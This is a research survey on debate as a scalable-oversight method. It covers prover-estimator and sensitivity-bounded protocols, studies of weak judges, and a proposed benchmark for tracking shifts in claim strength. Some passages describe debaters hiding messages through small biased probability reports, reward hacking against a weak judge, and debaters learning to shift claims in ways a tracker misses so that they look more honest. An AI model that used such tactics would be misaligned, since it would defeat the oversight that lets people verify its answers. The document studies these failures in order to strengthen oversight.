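*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* introduced a protocol for debaters with realistic limits on their computing power. The protocol avoids hidden flaws by having debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a significant sacrifice, because the debaters can no longer develop only the small part they disagree about.

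Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, again lets the debaters focus on one part of an argument. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns points in proportion to the error.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimator's probability will be off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding it.

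The estimator can also defeat a correct argument if the argument depends on every subclaim being right. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument made of subclaims it can answer, and that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without much more computing power. The guarantee is practical only when each step has few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

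In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) used this protocol to outline a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) for an imagined system that does research inside an AI company. They point out that a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, and that human judges who saw only the final subclaim might not notice. Cross-examination avoids this problem, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol can combine the two. The research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute includes both in its call for better debate protocols.

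The primes example suggests how ambiguity could defeat an estimator. The estimator might give each of the two counts a 50% probability, since each is correct on some reading but no single reading makes both correct. The prover could then say that one probability was too low and choose the reading that made that count correct, making the estimate wrong by 50 percentage points. If the estimator gave both counts a high probability, it would accept the false total. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that each subclaim has one correct answer.

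*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in a simpler protocol. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent either picks a subclaim for the next round or objects that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in individual subclaims. A correct objection wins the debate. The protocol measures sensitivity with a number, ρ. If the original claim is false, the opponent can choose subclaims at random with at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false one in each round.

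This makes broad claims much harder to check. Suppose a debater makes a claim about 60 firms, with one subclaim for each. "Every firm kept up its output" fails if a single subclaim is false, so ρ is 60. "Most firms kept up their output", backed by a list of 40 firms, fails only if at least 10 of those 40 subclaims are false, so ρ is 40/10, or 4. With three rounds at the same sensitivity, the opponent would catch a false "most" claim in at least one of every 64 debates on average, and about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. For a false "every" claim, the guaranteed rate is only one in 216,000 debates. A limit on ρ would therefore push debaters towards arguments that hold despite a few exceptions.

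Li and colleagues also improve the guarantee by making honesty the best strategy on each question, not just on average, whatever the opponent does. They prove that no protocol with access only to human judgments, and not to how people reach them, can do substantially better on these problems.

### Correct verdicts that still mislead

A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate and still form an unsupported belief about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge may conclude that maintenance was neglected, although the debate never tested that claim.

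They analyse this in a protocol where a debater reports a probability each round and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. A debater can convey a hidden message by shifting every report slightly in one direction. Shifts too small to justify a challenge barely affect the debater's chance of winning, but the information they convey builds up over the rounds.

Holland and colleagues suggest that the opponent should also be able to challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average, while a steady bias remains. A window of 100 rounds can reveal a bias about a tenth as large as one that would stand out in a single round, but the verifier has to do more checking.

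Their analysis concerns hidden information, but the same check might catch a debater that makes every claim slightly too strong. The check would need a trusted estimate of how strong each claim should be. It would also miss a debater that overstated the claims its case depended on and understated others by the same amount, because the errors would cancel.

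## How to test strength tracking in debates used for oversight

The judge in an oversight debate has to notice when a debater's claim changes between speeches. A model that records each debater's commitments and flags unannounced shifts, called a tracker, might help. Existing tests cover only parts of this task, and nobody seems to have measured whether a tracker improves a judge's verdicts.

### What fallacy benchmarks label

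*Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) lists 13 earlier fallacy datasets and what annotators labelled in each. They labelled short excerpts in five datasets, whole texts in three, exact spans of words in two, and pairs of messages, such as a post and a reply, in the other three. The pairs come closest to capturing a shift between turns, but they don't show what one speaker claimed at two different times.

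Two other well-known benchmarks, MAFALDA and CoCoLoFa, also cover only faults within a single passage. MAFALDA, which Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) used in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, has sentence-by-sentence labels for 200 examples and covers 23 types of fallacy. CoCoLoFa, which Singh (2026) describes in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, covers eight types in 7,706 comments on news. Ramponi and colleagues' own dataset has a "vagueness" label that includes words whose meaning shifts during an argument, as "between" did in the debate about primes, but each label applies to part of one social media post.

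Searches of arXiv found no benchmark of motte-and-bailey arguments or of claims that change strength between turns. The closest match is a test in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), in which a user presses a false belief on a model. The model fails if its last reply "retracts or softens a previously correct answer", so the grader must compare turns. But the grader already knows the right answer, the user is always wrong, and the model fails whether it openly says "I was wrong" or retreats silently.

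*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) comes closer to a tracker, with a dialogue system in which language models add statements to each speaker's list of commitments and remove them. Before adding a claim, a model checks whether the list already entails it, and discards the claim if so. This saves space but would hide Joan's retreat. Her claim about some firms follows from her claim about any staff, so it would not be added to her list, and her return to the bold claim would look like a duplicate. Peter's list would still show that he had conceded only the modest claim. A tracker therefore has to store weaker restatements even though they add no new commitment.

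### How much debate helps weaker judges

A tracker is useful only if judges gain something from the debate it tracks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the debates, a critic also read the answer, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The judge could always see the full problem, so the critic had no secret information to reveal.

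The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
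| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. In those pairings the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two the critic had no such advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from those of general ability. The result also depends on the prompt, since a simpler one cut the gain in the first pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3.

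The most important finding for a tracker is that rebuttals added nothing. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Retreats happen in rebuttals, so a tracker would help little if rebuttals contain nothing useful, but it might help a lot if they contain useful admissions that judges overlook.

Some evidence suggests that rebuttals can help a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to win favourable verdicts with wrong answers. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Adding a rebuttal made no further difference with the ordinary judge. But when the researchers switched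 off the judge's reasoning and limited the judge to short replies, a rebuttal kept its verdicts more accurate during training.

### Debate compared with cooperation

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two expert models try to find the truth together. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two experts disagreed and exactly one was right. In debates, each expert had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the experts looked for the specific point causing their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

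The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent. The last row shows what a judge would have scored by always picking the more accurate expert's first answer.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Two independent explanations | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Collaboration | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
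| More accurate expert's answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did no better than the 50% a judge would have scored by flipping a coin between the two experts, and it did worse than showing the judge two independently written explanations. Collaboration beat both on average, but only the second pair of experts did better together than their more accurate member did alone. The judge could not have known which expert was more accurate, so the last row is only a benchmark.

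Collaboration also left the judge little to decide, because the experts ended in agreement at least 96% of the time and the judge almost always accepted their answer. The judge had no warning when that answer was wrong. GPT-4o moved from the right answer to the wrong one in 36% of its turns. A tracker could help by showing which expert conceded and whether it gave a reason. With stronger judges, the advantage reversed and debate led by about three points.

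Human judges did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but stayed about the same when they heard one expert argue for one answer. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely by chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

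Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and word it differently. The instruction probably made the debates easier to follow, but it may also have removed some of the shifts in claim strength that a tracker would need to find.

### Judges who respond to tone

AI judges can mark down a correct answer because it sounds unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to the model's answer without changing its content. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but only 48% with hedges. It also rejected more of the wrong answers, because the hedges made it more likely to reject any answer. The larger Llama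 3 70B's acceptance rate for correct answers fell only from 95% to 92%, and human judges based their decisions on whether the answer was correct.

Those models are old, but later work reports related problems. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertive wording among 12 sources of bias and finds that even strong judges remain highly susceptible to several of them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers sound more confident. This raised the chance that the judge chose it by 0 to 2 percentage points with the most robust prompting method and by 8 to 14 with the least robust, so better prompting removed most of the effect in that test. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tries having the judge criticise its own verdict for bias, and includes confident wording as one of seven test cases.

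Reward models, which score answers during training, also tend to penalise uncertainty. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), they should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. The researchers' correction made the models more likely to prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one. When a model could already identify the right answer, it still preferred plain wording.

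Presentation affects people too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average among 369 people.

Judges' reactions to confidence complicate any test of a tracker. A debater who honestly narrows a claim will often add a hedge, and the judge may mark the debater down for it. The judge's accuracy could also improve merely because a flag makes one side look less confident.

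### A proposed test

The design below is a proposal that combines parts of the studies above. Nobody has run it.

The debates would be about questions whose answers researchers can check, such as whether a program meets its specification. As in the training data proposed earlier, researchers would edit one turn to make several versions of each debate. For example, the proposer might open with "The program sorts any list of numbers," and the critic might reply that it drops repeated numbers, so 3, 3, 1 becomes 1, 3. The table shows possible continuations and what the tracker should report for each.

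| Version | What the proposer says | Earlier claim | Direction | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted retreat | "My point is that it sorts any list without repeats." | Opening claim | Weaker | No |
| Announced revision | "You're right about repeats. I now claim only that it sorts lists without them." | Opening claim | Weaker | Yes |
| Harmless restatement | "Whatever list of numbers you give it, it puts them all in order." | Opening claim | Same | – |
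| Planted escalation, after the retreat | "As we've established, the program sorts any list, so it meets the specification." | The retreat | Stronger | No |

The restatement is harmless only in that its strength hasn't changed. It is still false, and the critic should say so. The tracker shouldn't flag it, because the tracker's job is to detect changes in strength, and a flag would be a poor way to point out a false claim.

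The tracker has to find the earlier claim without help, because matching statements is much of the difficulty in a long debate. So some planted shifts should come many turns after the original claim. To label the direction of each shift, researchers could reuse the status labels from the study of defensive writing, but they would have to add a label for whether the speaker acknowledged the change.

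Finding the claim, comparing it and recognising the acknowledgment need separate scores as well as a combined one. If a tracker gets each part right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only 51% of the time. A low combined score alone wouldn't show which parts caused the errors.

The last step is to see whether the judge benefits. The same judge model would read each debate afresh under four conditions:

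- The transcript alone.
- The transcript with the tracker's flags, each quoting the earlier and later statements.
- The transcript with perfect flags, taken from the researchers' record of what they planted.
- The transcript with the same number of flags on randomly chosen turns.

If perfect flags don't raise the judge's accuracy, there is no point in building a better tracker for that judge. If perfect flags help and the tracker's don't, the tracker is the problem. The random flags show whether judges do better simply because any flag makes them reread the debate.

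Half of the planted shifts in claim strength should go to debaters whose answer is right. If only the wrong side shifted, the judge could score well by voting against whichever debater the tracker flagged, without reading either statement. A tracker that passed such a test might do harm in real debates, where honest debaters also overstate a claim and then back away from it.

The test needs hundreds of debates. Suppose flags change 10% of the judge's verdicts from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 60% to 65%. About 470 debates, each judged with and without flags, would give an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual level of statistical significance. If different judges read the flagged and unflagged versions, the test would need nearly 1,500 debates in each condition.

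### Why most flags could be wrong

Planted transcripts will contain far more shifts than real ones, which makes a tracker look better than it is. At the rates assumed earlier (5% shifts, 80% of them detected, 10% false alarms), only about 30% of flags are right. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of shifts and the rate of false alarms.

| Shifts in 1,000 turns | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
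| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 50 | 1% | 40 | about 10 | 81% |
| 10 | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The first two rows describe the same tracker. It seems reliable on a test set in which half the turns contain shifts, but it would raise nearly one false alarm per ten-turn debate. Researchers should therefore report false alarms per debate, and run the tracker on unedited debates as well as those with planted shifts. *SAD* (2026), a dataset of multi-turn arguments from a Reddit forum where people post a view for others to challenge, could supply some of the unedited debates. Its labels cover stance and argumentative strategy, so researchers would still have to label the shifts.

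A 10% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. Singh trained a small model to detect fallacies using comments from CoCoLoFa. It did well on other comments from that collection, but on 300 new arguments, mostly from Reddit, it wrongly flagged 64% of the valid ones. Singh then added 703 pairs of arguments to the training data, each with a valid and a fallacious argument on the same topic in similar words. This cut false alarms to 26.7% and hardly changed the model's score on CoCoLoFa. Many of the valid test arguments contained phrases such as "experts say" that Singh had chosen to mislead detectors, so the rate on ordinary text may be lower.

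Singh's scores imply that the improved model caught about 95% of the fallacious arguments. In 1,000 turns with 50 shifts, a tracker with the same rates of true and false flags would produce about 48 true flags and 254 false ones, so only 16% of its flags would be right. This is only an illustration, because spotting fallacies is a different task from tracking strength. Singh's training method still applies, because the planted debates, like Singh's pairs, come in versions that differ in one respect. But it is hard to keep the wording of the versions similar. One of Singh's pairs contrasts a plant that died without sunlight with one that died after someone played rock music, and a model could learn to tell those apart by topic.

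A second tracker could check the first one's flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 32 true flags and about 10 false ones would remain, so 77% would be right. Two trackers trained on the same labels would probably share many mistakes, which would make the gain smaller.

### Disputed labels

Shifts in real debates, unlike planted ones, don't come with known labels, and people often disagree about them. Ramponi and colleagues had two experts label fallacies in 1,440 posts over five rounds. After each round, the experts discussed their differences and corrected only errors and lapses of attention. The work took about 380 hours. Final agreement on the type of fallacy was 0.54 on a coefficient suited to overlapping spans of text, and "vagueness", at 0.37, was among the hardest types to agree on. Discussion changed fewer labels in later rounds, which suggests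 that much of the remaining disagreement was about interpretation.

They kept both experts' labels and scored models against each set. A test of trackers could do the same. It could also have the tracker output the probability of a shift and compare that with the share of annotators who saw one. If seven of ten annotators think a claim became weaker, a tracker that outputs 70% should score better than one that outputs 100%.

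Researchers should report results on disputed turns separately from results on planted shifts. When the tracker is uncertain, it could ask the debater which claim the debater is defending. If the opening claim was vague, it would be better for the tracker to cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater.

### Debaters that learn to avoid the tracker

A tracker that works in a one-off test may stop working once developers use it in training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Whichever prompt it had, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. In their experiment, limiting the length of critiques was enough to prevent this.

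Telling debaters to announce revisions would probably fail if unannounced changes in claim strength won more debates. If debaters lost points for shifts the tracker flagged, they could learn to shift in ways it doesn't detect. The number of flags would then fall, and the debaters would seem to have become more honest.

A drop in the number of flags can mean that debaters shift their claims less often or that the tracker misses more shifts. Suppose a tracker correctly flags 40 shifts per 1,000 turns at the start of training, when it detects 80% of them, and 10 at the end. If it still detects 80%, the number of shifts has fallen from 50 to about 12. If there are still 50, its detection rate has fallen to 20%. To find out which happened, people would have to label a fresh random sample of turns at several points in training. Kenton and colleagues monitored their judge in a similar way by comparing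 its verdicts with the known answers throughout training. Using a second tracker that never affects the reward would take less human work, but it may miss the same shifts.

### Protecting honest concessions

Many debate formats forbid or penalize conceding. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, the experts couldn't change their answers, and Irving and colleagues' rule treats a switch as a loss. Elasky and colleagues' format is a better starting point because the critic can agree with the proposer and both can win, but neither can change sides partway through. The test would need to let a proposer narrow a supporting claim and still win if the answer is right.

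Researchers could measure how much conceding a point hurts the proposer by running debates in which the answer is correct but one supporting claim is too broad. The proposer keeps the broad claim in one version, narrows it silently in another, and narrows it openly in a third. All three should contain the same number of hedges, so that the judge's dislike of hedges doesn't affect the comparison. If the judge accepts the answer 80% of the time when the proposer keeps the broad claim and 65% when it narrows the claim openly, the proposer loses 15 percentage points by being honest. A useful tracker should reduce that loss by showing the judge that the answer doesn't depend on the part the proposer gave up.

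A debater flagged for silently changing the strength of a claim may still have the right answer. Rejecting that answer to punish the change would make the judge less accurate, but debaters have no reason to announce their revisions if silent ones go unpunished. The judge should therefore decide only whether the answer is right, and a separate penalty, like the one proposed earlier for training announced revision, should apply to the unannounced change.
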